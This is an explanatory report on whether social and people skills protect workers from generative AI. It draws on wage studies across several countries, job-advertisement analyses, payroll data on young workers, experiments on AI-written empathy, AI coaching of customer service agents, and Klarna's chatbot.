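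Aghion and colleagues explain this by arguing that social skills are hard to judge in advance. School grades give an employer some idea of cognitive skill, but neither the employer nor the worker knows at first how good the worker will be with colleagues. As the firm finds out, it raises the pay of those who are good with colleagues in order to keep them. People also leave these jobs sooner, as one would expect if some prove unsuited to them. The claim is narrower in the abstract of a newer version, *Wage Growth of Less Educated Workers* (2026), which says that "a significant fraction" of less educated workers in social jobs enjoy this pay growth, so many may gain little.

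The British and American results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Kim and Kwon found that the pay advantage of sociable high-school graduates over shy ones had not grown between generations. Aghion and colleagues tested whether pay rises faster with tenure in jobs that involve a lot of teamwork, but not whether that advantage had grown. They also had no measure of individuals' social skills, so a sociable warehouse worker counts as low-skill in their data if the job requires little teamwork. Both results could hold in the same country if sociability has always raised pay a little for workers without degrees and some of them reach jobs where it raises pay more.

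The Finnish results are harder to reconcile with the American finding. In Finland, earnings grew fastest among extraverts with low cognitive scores, and Izadi and Tuhkuri found a similar pattern when they split men by college education instead. Employment may explain some of the difference. The Finnish gain came largely from sociable men being in work, whereas Kim and Kwon's split by education covers only the hourly wages of men who had jobs. Deming found a growing link between social skill and full-time work. If that link also held for high-school graduates, the wage figures would leave out some of their gain. The Finnish men were also about ten years older, and the two labour markets are so different that there is no reason to expect them to reward the same people.

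### Women

Much of this evidence covers only men. The Swedish and Finnish scores come from male conscripts, and Kim and Kwon excluded women partly because so many entered paid work during the period. A rise in the return for men does not show that employers reward the same behaviour in women.

Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2018), cited by Edin and colleagues, argue that women have become more common in high-wage occupations because social skills have become more important in those jobs. This explanation requires that women are on average better at the social parts of the jobs, or that employers believe they are. Weaker discrimination and the growing number of women with degrees may have contributed too. Women's larger share of these jobs does not show that they get the same pay return to social skills as men.

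In the British data, both women and men without higher education earned more as they got older if they worked in jobs that required social skills. But men made up about 66% of the workers in those jobs, compared with 54% of the whole sample. One reason may be how Aghion and colleagues scored occupations. Their index includes listening and noticing how others react, but also leading others, being responsible for their results and how serious mistakes would be. A supervisor's job can therefore score highly even if it requires little tact.

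### What the returns may be measuring

The studies measure both skill and pay in different ways, so their returns are not directly comparable.

| Country | What counted as social or noncognitive skill | What counted as pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | A psychologist's rating at 18 or 19 | Full-time equivalent monthly wage |
| Finland | Yes-or-no answers about sociability and energy, at about 20 | Annual earnings |
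| Germany | Questionnaire answers at 17 | Hourly wage in the first job |
| United States | Two ratings of one's own outgoingness | Hourly wage at 23 to 33 |
| Britain | The demands of the occupation | Hourly wage, as time with the employer grows |

Only the Swedish measure involves someone else's judgement of how a person behaves. In the abstract of the published version, *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (2022), Edin and colleagues call it a measure of "teamwork and leadership skill". But the psychologist never saw the young man work in a team. The score is based on the impression he made on a stranger in 25 minutes, much like a job interviewer's assessment. The Swedish return may therefore partly reflect self-presentation. Men who made a good impression at 18 may have continued to do so when employers filled better jobs and decided promotions, without being better colleagues. The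 growing link between the interview score and management jobs is as consistent with this explanation as with the one about productivity.

Class is another possible explanation. A psychologist may find a boy mature partly because he speaks and behaves like the sons of professionals, and his family may also help him into a good job. The main Swedish estimates compare men of the same age and cognitive score, but not men from similar families. Both the Swedish and the Finnish researchers used brothers' scores to check for measurement error, but this does not rule out class, because brothers share a family background. However, a constant class advantage would raise the return in every year, so class could explain the doubling only if family background had become more valuable or more closely tied to the interview score.

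Confidence probably does not explain why the pay return to extraversion rose in Finland. When Izadi and Tuhkuri took into account separate scores for self-confidence and the wish to lead, the return was lower but rose slightly faster.

The return to a skill can also change because workers change, even if employers value the skill as much as before. *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the falling American return to cognitive skill to changes in how that skill is distributed among young people. Similar changes could affect the estimated return to social skills. The Swedish and Finnish researchers scored men relative to others born in the same year, so one standard deviation may reflect a larger difference in actual skill in one generation than in another.

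Comparable data on social and emotional skills across countries are only starting to appear. In 2023, 29 of the 31 countries and economies in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills asked adults questions from the same personality inventory, according to the OECD's *What are social and emotional skills and why do they matter*. The previous round had no such questions, so the survey cannot yet show a trend.

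The cause of the rise is also uncertain. Izadi told the Finnish research institute VATT, in *Extroversion has become more valued in the labour market*, that new service jobs and jobs requiring teamwork could explain it, but that the root cause is "still an open question". The Swedish wage data end in 2013, the Finnish in 2015 and the British in 2018, all before generative AI was in common use. The youngest people in the German study were about 19 when ChatGPT appeared, but Navarini compared generations and did not estimate any effect of AI.

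## Jobs, pay and job advertisements since 2022

Employers can rewrite a job advertisement long before their payroll changes, so advertisements provide some of the earliest data on whether generative AI increases demand for people skills. Academic researchers found that employers asked for slightly less social skill in the roles that adopted AI, while the consulting firm PwC announced that AI was increasing the emphasis on human skills. Much of this apparent conflict arises because they counted different things.

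### What employers ask for

Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills*, studied 8.4 million advertisements that 596 listed US companies posted between 2021 and 2024. They treated a type of role as adopting AI if at least one advertisement for it named a tool such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, or used a term such as "large language model". They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in these roles after ChatGPT's launch with changes in other roles in the same occupation. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, as they had before the launch.

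In the roles that adopted AI, the share of listed skills that were social fell by 0.144 percentage points, or 4.5% of the average share. The fall is small, but unlikely to be due to chance. If every advertisement listed 30 skills (a made-up figure for illustration), it would be equivalent to one advertisement in 23 dropping one social skill. Computer skills fell by 8.8% and project management rose by 4.1%, although the rise is on the edge of statistical significance. Managing a project involves a lot of coordination, so some employers may have replaced a vague request for teamwork with a more specific one for project management.

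Gulati and colleagues suggest that AI is splitting work into more self-contained pieces, which would leave workers with less to coordinate. In Deming's model, this would mean that workers trade fewer tasks. But Gulati and colleagues did not observe how anyone worked. Over half of the advertisements that mentioned AI were for computing and mathematical jobs, so the result provides little evidence about nurses or estate agents. Customer service was a separate category, and demand for it did not clearly change.

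PwC's best-known figure on this subject comes from *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026), its annual "barometer" of AI and jobs. According to the summary, the jobs most exposed to AI are adding tasks that rely on "human-intensive skills" 2.5 times faster than the least exposed jobs. The barometer draws on more than a billion job advertisements, but this figure comes instead from the tasks added to the O*NET database between 2022 and 2025. PwC scored each task from 0 to 1 for how much it relies on human capabilities. New tasks averaged 0.47 in the most exposed quarter of occupations and 0.19 in the least exposed quarter. The 2.5 is the ratio of those averages and doesn't measure how fast jobs are adding such tasks.

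The ratio also doesn't show that exposed jobs are becoming more human. PwC gives no score for the tasks these jobs already had, and those may have differed just as much. Lawyers are among the most exposed workers in PwC's index, and they dealt with clients long before ChatGPT. The index rates occupations by the abilities they require, including oral expression, so jobs that involve a lot of talking can score as highly exposed from the start. The human capabilities also include creativity and judgement, which a person can exercise alone.

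PwC's findings on entry-level jobs are based on advertisements. In the most exposed American entry-level jobs, 52% of newly requested skills were ones that employers had previously asked for mainly in experienced staff, compared with 7% in the least exposed. These skills include team building and people management, but also data-driven decision making. Between 2019 and 2025, advertisements for the most exposed entry-level jobs rose by 35% where the jobs asked for such skills and fell by 10% where they did not. The counting method may have produced part of this gap. PwC calls a skill new to an occupation if it appears more than ten times in 2025 and no more than five times in 2019. An occupation whose advertisements are increasing will pass that threshold more easily, even if each employer wants the same skills as before.

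The Wharton–Accenture Skills Index gives mixed evidence on the demand for people skills. *The Skills Mismatch Economy* (Bradlow, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) compared over 100 million American job advertisements with over 150 million online profiles. It reports that since 2022 demand for writing and routine analysis has fallen, while sales and communication "hold strong". But communication, teamwork and leadership are also among the skills in greatest surplus, which means workers list them more often than employers ask for them. Workers may not have all the skills they list. Anyone can write "good communicator" on a profile, so the phrase does little to distinguish applicants.

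The index also puts a dollar value on skills, using a model that predicts the salary in an advertisement from the skills listed there. The model does not isolate what a skill adds to pay. For example, treatment planning raises the predicted salary, but health professionals who plan treatments are well paid for other reasons too. The results for particular jobs also need care, because the summary links strategic analysis to salaries nearly $8,000 higher for sales representatives, but the main text lists it among the skills that lower their predicted salary.

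PwC and Accenture both sell advice on adopting AI and reorganising staff around it. In its barometer, PwC tells business leaders to "invest in agentic AI", and one of the Accenture authors leads efforts to bring generative AI products to market. The message that firms should buy AI and develop their people suits both companies. Their data may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to check how they built each headline figure. PwC's press release for the barometer is titled *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), but the 62% wage premium it reports is for AI skills.

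| Source | Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulati and colleagues | Social skills as a share of skills in advertisements | Roles that adopted AI and other roles in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT | 4.5% fall |
| PwC | Reliance of new O*NET tasks on human capabilities | Most and least exposed occupations | 0.47 and 0.19 |
| Bradlow and colleagues | Demand for skills in advertisements | Changes since 2022 | Sales and communication steady, writing down |

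All three results could be true at once. If a company dropped "teamwork" from its advertisements for programmers but hired more account managers, social skills would become less common within one role and more common across the company. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, show that both kinds of change are large. They used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million American advertisements and judge which of them AI could speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the fall in average exposure to AI came from firms advertising different jobs, and 39.5% from changes in the tasks within the same kind of job. Gulati and colleagues' method can detect only changes within the same kind of job. However, lower exposure does not necessarily mean more contact with people, because manual work such as boiler repair also has low exposure.

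Wang and colleagues also point out that O*NET resurveys each occupation only about every five years. Some of the "new" tasks in PwC's figure may therefore reflect older changes that the database recorded late.

### Young workers and customer service

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers. Their latest paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

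Young people's employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers saw no comparable fall, and there was no sign of mass job losses across the economy. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid.

Customer service is the best test of the claim that people skills protect workers from AI, because its staff talk to people all day. In draft slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of young software developers had fallen by 20% since late 2022, with "similar findings for customer service". So talking to customers all day did not protect young staff. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll results, contrasts customer service with home health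 aides, who do "relational and physical work". Employment of aides grew most in the same young age group. But aides also lift, wash and dress people, which a chatbot cannot do. The growth could be due to this physical work, or to an ageing population.

The revised payroll study offers one explanation for why experienced workers have done better. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring. Calming an angry client and diagnosing a strange noise in an engine both depend largely on tacit knowledge. The finding therefore suggests that experience protects workers, but it does not show whether experience in dealing with people does so in particular.

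Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and when they allow for remote work and rising interest rates. However, it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

### Pay in exposed jobs

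In the payroll data, base pay has changed much less than employment. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) find almost the reverse in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, which studies American industries that rely heavily on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. After ChatGPT's release, advertised wages fell by 8.7% and starting wages by 10.8% in occupations near the top of the exposure ranking (the 90th percentile), relative to those near the bottom (the 10th). They detected no change in total employment.

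The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so weaker demand for their work should show first in the wages offered to new recruits. Azar and colleagues found a relative decline of 4.9% in government figures for the hourly pay of all workers, about half the decline in starting wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found their employment gap only among the youngest workers, and a fall in such a small group may hardly change an occupation's total employment. The starting wages are somewhat uncertain because the data company Revelio partly estimates them from job titles, places and other information.

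By 2026, the relative decline in starting pay was about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no clear effect in senior positions. Senior staff often have clients who know them and colleagues who depend on them, so relationships may have protected their pay. The same pattern would appear if AI were worse at senior work. Among junior staff, pay fell for every age group, including people over 40, which is evidence against a general advantage from maturity or long experience of dealing with people.

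Workers in exposed jobs also moved directly to new employers less often. The rate of such moves fell by 2.8 percentage points, a 29% drop from its earlier level, and workers' decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay. Azar and colleagues conclude that employers have gained power over wages. If so, workers whose people skills make a team more productive may struggle to get higher pay for it, because they would usually need an offer from another employer.

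British data are less clear. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) find that pay in occupations more exposed to AI has fallen by about 2% since 2022 relative to pay in less exposed ones, but the decline began before ChatGPT. Advertisements for exposed jobs also fell, but after the researchers adjusted for how easily people can do each job from home, the overall link between exposure and advertisements was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They conclude that neither result establishes an effect of generative AI.

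The jobs that people can do on a laptop at home are largely the jobs that a language model can help with, so the effects of remote work can be hard to separate from those of AI. Henseke and colleagues cite a study by Lambert and Schindler that attributes the decline in early-career hiring to remote work rather than AI. They also cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no detectable effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours despite rapid adoption. But the payroll study and Azar and colleagues both accounted for remote work, and their main findings held. The American evidence is fairly strong that beginners in jobs exposed to AI have fallen behind, but weaker that AI is the cause.

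### At equal exposure, did more social jobs do better?

None of these studies settles whether people skills protected workers from AI. A good test would compare jobs that are equally exposed to AI but involve different amounts of contact with other people. If people skills complement AI, the more social jobs should have grown faster or paid better since 2022.

The closest attempt comes from Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT, who devised the scores that PwC used. Their paper, *The EPOCH of AI*, which MIT Sloan (2025) announced in March of that year, rates tasks on five groups of human capabilities whose initials form the word EPOCH. Rigobon's slides for MIT Sloan (2026) give the contents of each group:

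| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Empathy | Emotional intelligence, communication, cooperation |
| Presence | Physical presence, trust, non-verbal cues, belonging |
| Opinion | Moral judgement, critical thinking, integrity |
| Creativity | Imagination, originality, challenging conventions |
| Hope | Vision, motivation, grit, leadership |

MIT Sloan reports that tasks with a high risk of automation were associated with job losses, as were tasks that AI could help people do faster. All five EPOCH groups were associated with employment growth. Based on this evidence, Loaiza told ABC News that very human-intensive jobs are "probably more robust", according to MIT News's summary of the interview.

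That is encouraging for human work in general, but less so for social skills. Hope had the strongest link with employment growth and opinion the second strongest, ahead of empathy and presence, the two most social groups. Hope includes leadership and motivating others, but also grit, which is useful to someone who works alone. The data run from 2016 to 2024, so most of the period came before ChatGPT. Employment in nursing and social care could have grown over those years because people were living longer, regardless of AI.

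EPOCH scores may also be linked to growth because human-intensive jobs are less exposed to AI. People skills would still be protecting workers in that case. If a job consists mostly of comforting patients and AI cannot comfort them, the need for people skills prevents AI from doing the job. Comparing jobs with equal exposure would miss this benefit, because it would compare that job with others that AI also cannot do. It would reveal a second benefit, that people skills become more valuable once AI is used in a job. Cowen and many career advisers are forecasting this second benefit when they tell lawyers or consultants to rely on their skill with clients.

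Software developers and customer service staff provide a crude comparison of this kind. Both occupations are highly exposed to AI, and young workers lost ground in both, although customer service involves far more contact with the public. Two occupations are too few for a proper test, however. Customer service is also often scripted, and many people can do it, so its decline is weak evidence about skilled negotiation.

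It is hard to establish that two jobs are equally exposed to AI, because exposure scores depend on the model that produces them. Henseke and colleagues asked nine AI models to rate the same tasks with the same instructions, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model. The models agreed much more closely on how jobs ranked, so researchers could still compare jobs by rank. They would also need a separate measure of interpersonal content, because a single "human-intensive" score combines it with judgement and creativity.

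### If AI makes social tasks easier

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, add a third possibility to the usual assumption that AI either does a task or leaves it to people. A person may still do the task but need less skill to do it well, which they call simplification. For instance, a nervous manager who has to give an employee bad news could ask a chatbot for suggestions and rehearse the conversation. The manager still does the talking, but performs closer to the level of a colleague with a natural talent for it.

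In their model, each worker has five skills (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), and each task requires a certain level of each. A worker's productivity on a task is

f(h, r) = ∏ h_s^ω_s × exp(−η Σ min(h_s − r_s, 0)²)

where h_s is the worker's level of skill s and r_s is the level that the task requires. The first part makes more skilled workers better at everything, by an amount that depends on ω (omega). The second part is a penalty for falling short of what the task requires. Workers who meet the requirement pay no penalty, and because the shortfall is squared, being two levels short is four times as serious as being one level short.

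Althoff and Reichardt estimate η (eta) at 0.044, which by the formula means that a worker one level short on O*NET's seven-point scale loses 4.3% of output on the task. In a hypothetical negotiation where AI reduces the required social skill from level 5 to level 4, a worker at level 4 would no longer lose that output.

| Worker's social skill | Output lost before AI | Output lost after AI | Gain from simplification |
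|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| 4 | 4% | 0% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AI can reduce the pay return to a skill without being able to replace anyone who has it. When AI helps more people negotiate nearly as well as the best negotiator, their competition pushes down the relative pay for negotiating, even though the best negotiator is as skilled as before.

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model using the careers of Americans in the same 1979 survey that Deming used. Before AI, social skill had the second-largest effect on productivity across all tasks, after mathematics. They then asked several language models how far AI could speed up, take over or simplify each of O*NET's 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI could do 22% of tasks by itself, and simplification most often lowered the required skill by one level. Skill requirements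 fell most for time management, writing, judgement and critical thinking, and least for repairing, maintaining and installing equipment.

The model predicts that the returns to all five skills will fall, with verbal skill falling most, manual and mathematical skill least, and social skill in between. These losses are small compared with the overall gains. People starting work in the moderate scenario gain the equivalent of a permanent 37% pay rise on average, and each extra level of verbal skill reduces that gain by the equivalent of 0.8% of pay. A sociable worker is therefore better off than without AI, but has a smaller lead over less sociable colleagues. Among university subjects, law, political science and sociology lose value relative to engineering and architecture. Cosmetology, which combines manual work with client contact, is among the fields that gain.

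Some real data support simplification. In occupations where the model predicts more of it, the specialist vocabulary in job advertisements has declined sharply since 2022, although the trend was no different from that in other occupations before then. Experiments in several occupations have also found that AI helps less skilled workers most. But this evidence is about expertise in general, and nobody has yet shown that AI reduces the social skill that a negotiation or a difficult conversation requires.

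The prediction for social skill is less certain for other reasons too. The measure of social skill combines how outgoing people said they were with their self-esteem and sense of control over their lives, two traits that Deming treated separately as noncognitive skill. The estimates of what AI can do come from AI models, including GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, that are now well behind the best. In the moderate scenario, the predicted rise in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3% when Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting AI, although wage inequality still falls.

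The model also leaves out most of the ways people skills might protect workers. Its workers do not swap tasks with colleagues, so social skill cannot make a team more productive than its members would be separately. Employers know exactly what each person can produce, so nobody gets a job by interviewing well, and buyers do not care whether a human did the work or which human it was. The predicted fall applies only to social skill as an ability to do tasks. If AI helps everyone negotiate competently, clients may well choose between negotiators on trust or charm, and the model cannot be used to estimate what that would be worth.

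Its predictions vary widely among occupations that involve working with people. For the group of health professionals that includes radiologists, the model predicts more jobs and roughly average wage growth. Radiologists' record so far is similar. Between 2016 and 2024 their employment grew by 23%, compared with 10% for all occupations, while their pay grew by 30%, compared with 37%. The model predicts that telemarketers, whose whole job is to persuade strangers, will be among the biggest losers. AI can do all 12 of the tasks that O*NET lists for them, so simplification hardly matters, and the predicted harm is mostly fewer jobs rather than lower relative pay.

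## How well AI does interpersonal work

AI can now simulate human interaction well in short written exchanges, whereas much of the older case for people skills assumed that computers did this badly. In experiments, people rate AI's words of comfort as more compassionate than those of trained volunteers, and customers are more polite to support staff who get suggestions from AI. But good wording does not by itself make AI an acceptable replacement for a person, since people may value a kind message less once they learn that AI wrote it. Employers may still adopt a service that customers like less if it is much cheaper to run.

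### Comforting people in writing

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people in Canada and the United States. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. For each account, they rated the compassion of a reply from GPT-4 and a reply from a person on a scale of 1 to 5, and chose the better reply. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten writers, as ranked by students and research assistants. In the last two, they came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

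| Experiment | Who wrote the human replies | AI's lead when raters did not know the source | AI's lead when they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected lay writers | 0.58 points | Not tested |
| 2 | Selected lay writers | 0.65 points | 0.27 points |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 points | 0.38 points |
| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | Not tested | 0.50 points |

AI's lead in the first experiment was 0.73 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. In the third, participants who did not know the source preferred AI's reply to the volunteer's 74% of the time, compared with 62% for those who did know. AI's lead was bigger for replies to bad experiences than to good ones.

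Participants in the fourth experiment also rated how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. They rated the AI replies higher on all three, with the largest gap on caring (3.24 against 2.69), even though they all knew which replies came from AI.

The result is weaker evidence against crisis workers' skills than it seems. These volunteers train to help callers by telephone, where they can hear a voice and ask questions, but in this study they wrote one reply to a stranger's story. Their replies scored no higher than those of the selected lay writers, so the test may have missed whatever their training adds. Each group also had only five writers, so a couple of terse ones could have lowered the human average. Finally, the raters were judging replies to someone else's troubles rather than their own.

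Longer answers may explain some of AI's lead. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which health professionals found a chatbot's answers to patients' questions more empathic than doctors', but the chatbot's were also longer. Busy doctors don't have time to write at length to every patient, so the comparison is a poor test of how much they care. Employers may not mind, because long, attentive replies cost very little when AI writes them. "It's always available, it's never tired, it's always patient," the psychologist Desmond Ong said of AI in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

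### When people know that AI wrote the reply

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants judged AI-written messages that were labelled as coming from either AI or a person. According to the Hebrew University Psychology Department, people found the messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. The effect held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. It came mainly from messages that stressed sharing the other person's feelings and caring about them.

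These findings are compatible with AI's lead in the other experiments. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts, and AI's were good enough to stay ahead when the sources were labelled, though labelling cut the lead by more than half. Rubin and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the label. If a person and an AI system wrote equally good replies, the person would probably score higher. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong and colleagues, finds the same opposing effects of text quality and labelling across recent research.

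AI's lead may also be smaller among the people who receive the replies. In another study that Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite, recipients felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the replies were correctly labelled as AI or human.

People do not necessarily choose the source whose replies they rate most highly. When they wanted emotional engagement, participants in the Rubin and colleagues studies consistently chose a human. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an instant one from a chatbot. This is encouraging for human workers, although people who are willing to wait for a human reply may not be willing to pay for one.

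Even a person's own message can lose value if the reader suspects that AI helped. Some participants suspected this without being prompted, and they rated the supposedly human replies as less empathic and supportive. A counsellor or account manager who uses AI to answer clients faster could lose some of the advantage of being human, even if the messages are well written. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warned in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow". If she is right, workers may find it easier to show that they care in person than in writing.

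These ratings don't show that AI can sustain a relationship or make a patient better. The exchanges in the Rubin studies were brief, and Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* calls for research on prolonged emotional support. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* calls for studies of patient outcomes, missed diagnoses and long-term effects on the therapeutic relationship. The closest evidence on outcomes in this research comes from another experiment cited by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, in which people who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes reported emotional and psychological benefits, whether they believed they were talking to AI or to a human. A single conversation is very different from months of care by the same nurse or therapist.

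### Coaching customer service staff

AI can also coach workers who lack people skills. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' software questions in written chats. From autumn 2020, the software company gave agents an assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. The assistant's developers gave the best agents' chats extra weight in training, then trained it further to favour empathetic replies.

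Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in their performance with changes among colleagues who did not yet have it. On average, the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%. The weakest fifth of agents gained 36%, while the strongest fifth showed no clear change. Agents in their first month also gained the most, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

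Customers also became more polite. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the tone of their messages improved by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. The agents' own tone hardly changed, because it was already very positive. In satisfaction surveys, customers were no more likely to recommend the agent.

The assistant supplied technical answers as well as tactful wording, so this study cannot show how much of the gain came from each. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea. It reports a randomised trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, covering 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year's experience. About half of them got an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. This assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, in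 text that the agent could send with one click.

Agents with access to the AI assistant identified problems 7.9% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The effect is small partly because they used its suggestions in fewer than a third of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that, for agents who took up the assistant because they had access, using it in every chat would raise ratings by 0.184 points. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, whether or not the agent had access. This happened after 38% of chats.

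In the Alibaba trial, customers were happier with the conversation when agents had the AI assistant, even though those agents solved no more of their problems. Agents with the assistant sent more of the messages in each chat, while customers wrote less and more often just agreed. Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges did not change during the trial, so the assistant could not give agents anything more to offer. AI therefore seems able to partly make up for weak communication skills, although customers may simply have liked getting a faster answer.

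### Smaller gaps between workers

In both companies the weakest agents gained most, and the strongest agents' work got slightly worse in some respects.

| Measure | Effect on the weakest fifth | Effect on the strongest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour (software company) | 36% rise | No clear change |
| Share of problems solved (software company) | Rise | Small fall |
| Customer rating out of 5 (Alibaba) | 0.81-point rise | 0.28-point fall |
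| Repeat contacts within three days (Alibaba) | No clear change | 0.9-percentage-point rise |

The Alibaba ratings probably exaggerate how far the gap narrowed. Some agents land in the bottom fifth because of unlucky ratings and would recover without the assistant. The bottom fifth's average rating rose by 0.80 points after they got the assistant, and Ni and colleagues attribute almost exactly that improvement to AI, so their estimate allows for almost no natural recovery. The narrowing itself is more believable than its size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the same problem at the software company and found that output rose at every skill level after the assistant arrived. If luck had caused the narrowing, the best agents' output should have fallen.

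Ni and colleagues suggest that AI disrupted the way the best agents worked. These agents often handle several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent more time in their other chats. Their replies became about 9% slower, and more customers came back within ten minutes. At the software company, top agents followed the suggestions more often over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that a good agent who sees an adequate suggestion may stop looking for a better one.

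AI coaching can reduce the value of a skill without replacing anyone. Suppose one agent solves 1.5 problems an hour and a more skilled colleague solves 3 (both figures are invented). If AI raises the first agent's output by 36% and leaves the second's unchanged, the first solves about 2 an hour and the skilled agent's lead falls from 100% to 47%. Her employer then has less reason to pay extra for her, as in Althoff and Reichardt's account of simplification.

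The developers trained the assistant on the best agents' chats, so beginners picked up some of those agents' ways of dealing with customers. After the assistant was introduced, weaker and stronger agents worded their messages more alike, mostly because the weaker agents changed their wording. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that supplying this training material makes top agents more valuable to the firm, and suggest that firms may need to pay people for it.

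Some agents also seem to have learned from the suggestions. When technical failures cut off the AI assistant, agents who had followed its advice closely still finished chats faster than before they had it, but agents who had mostly ignored it did not. The estimates are imprecise because failures were rare, but they suggest that practising with AI can improve a worker's own skill. If so, beginners can take that skill to another employer, and skilled agents face more competition even from people working without AI.

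It is unclear whether the agents earned more. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and thought the assistant might have increased them. They also said companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them, so any increase might not last. Newer agents with the assistant were less likely to quit, which saves the company money on recruitment and training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. The need for agents might not fall if better service leads more customers to ask for help, but payroll data since 2022 show falling employment among young customer service staff.

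Evidence from customer service applies only partly to persuasion and negotiation. At Alibaba, company rules determine what an agent may offer, and both the agent and the customer want the problem solved, whereas two people haggling over a price want opposite things. AI coaching could make a nervous negotiator more effective, but much of the gain may cancel out if the other side gets equally good coaching.

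### Klarna's partial change of course

Replacing staff is a harder test, because customers then deal with AI directly. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. In February 2024 it announced that its chatbot, built with OpenAI, was handling two thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). Klarna expected to gain $40 million from it.

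In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He promised more investment in human support. The change was smaller than it sounded, though many people took it as evidence that AI could not do the job. Klarna began a trial in which remote workers could log in and take customer enquiries when they chose. Newswav's *Klarna's AI replaced 700 workers* reported that only two people had started. Siemiatkowski hoped that such workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna already used through outsourcing firms, as PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* explains. So he mainly planned to replace some human agents with others, and Klarna had kept thousands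 of them even while it promoted its chatbot.

Klarna also kept using AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company would still not replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents. Siemiatkowski said on an earnings call that by November 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). In early 2026 Klarna reported that it had 49% fewer employees than at the end of 2022, while its revenue had grown by 104%.

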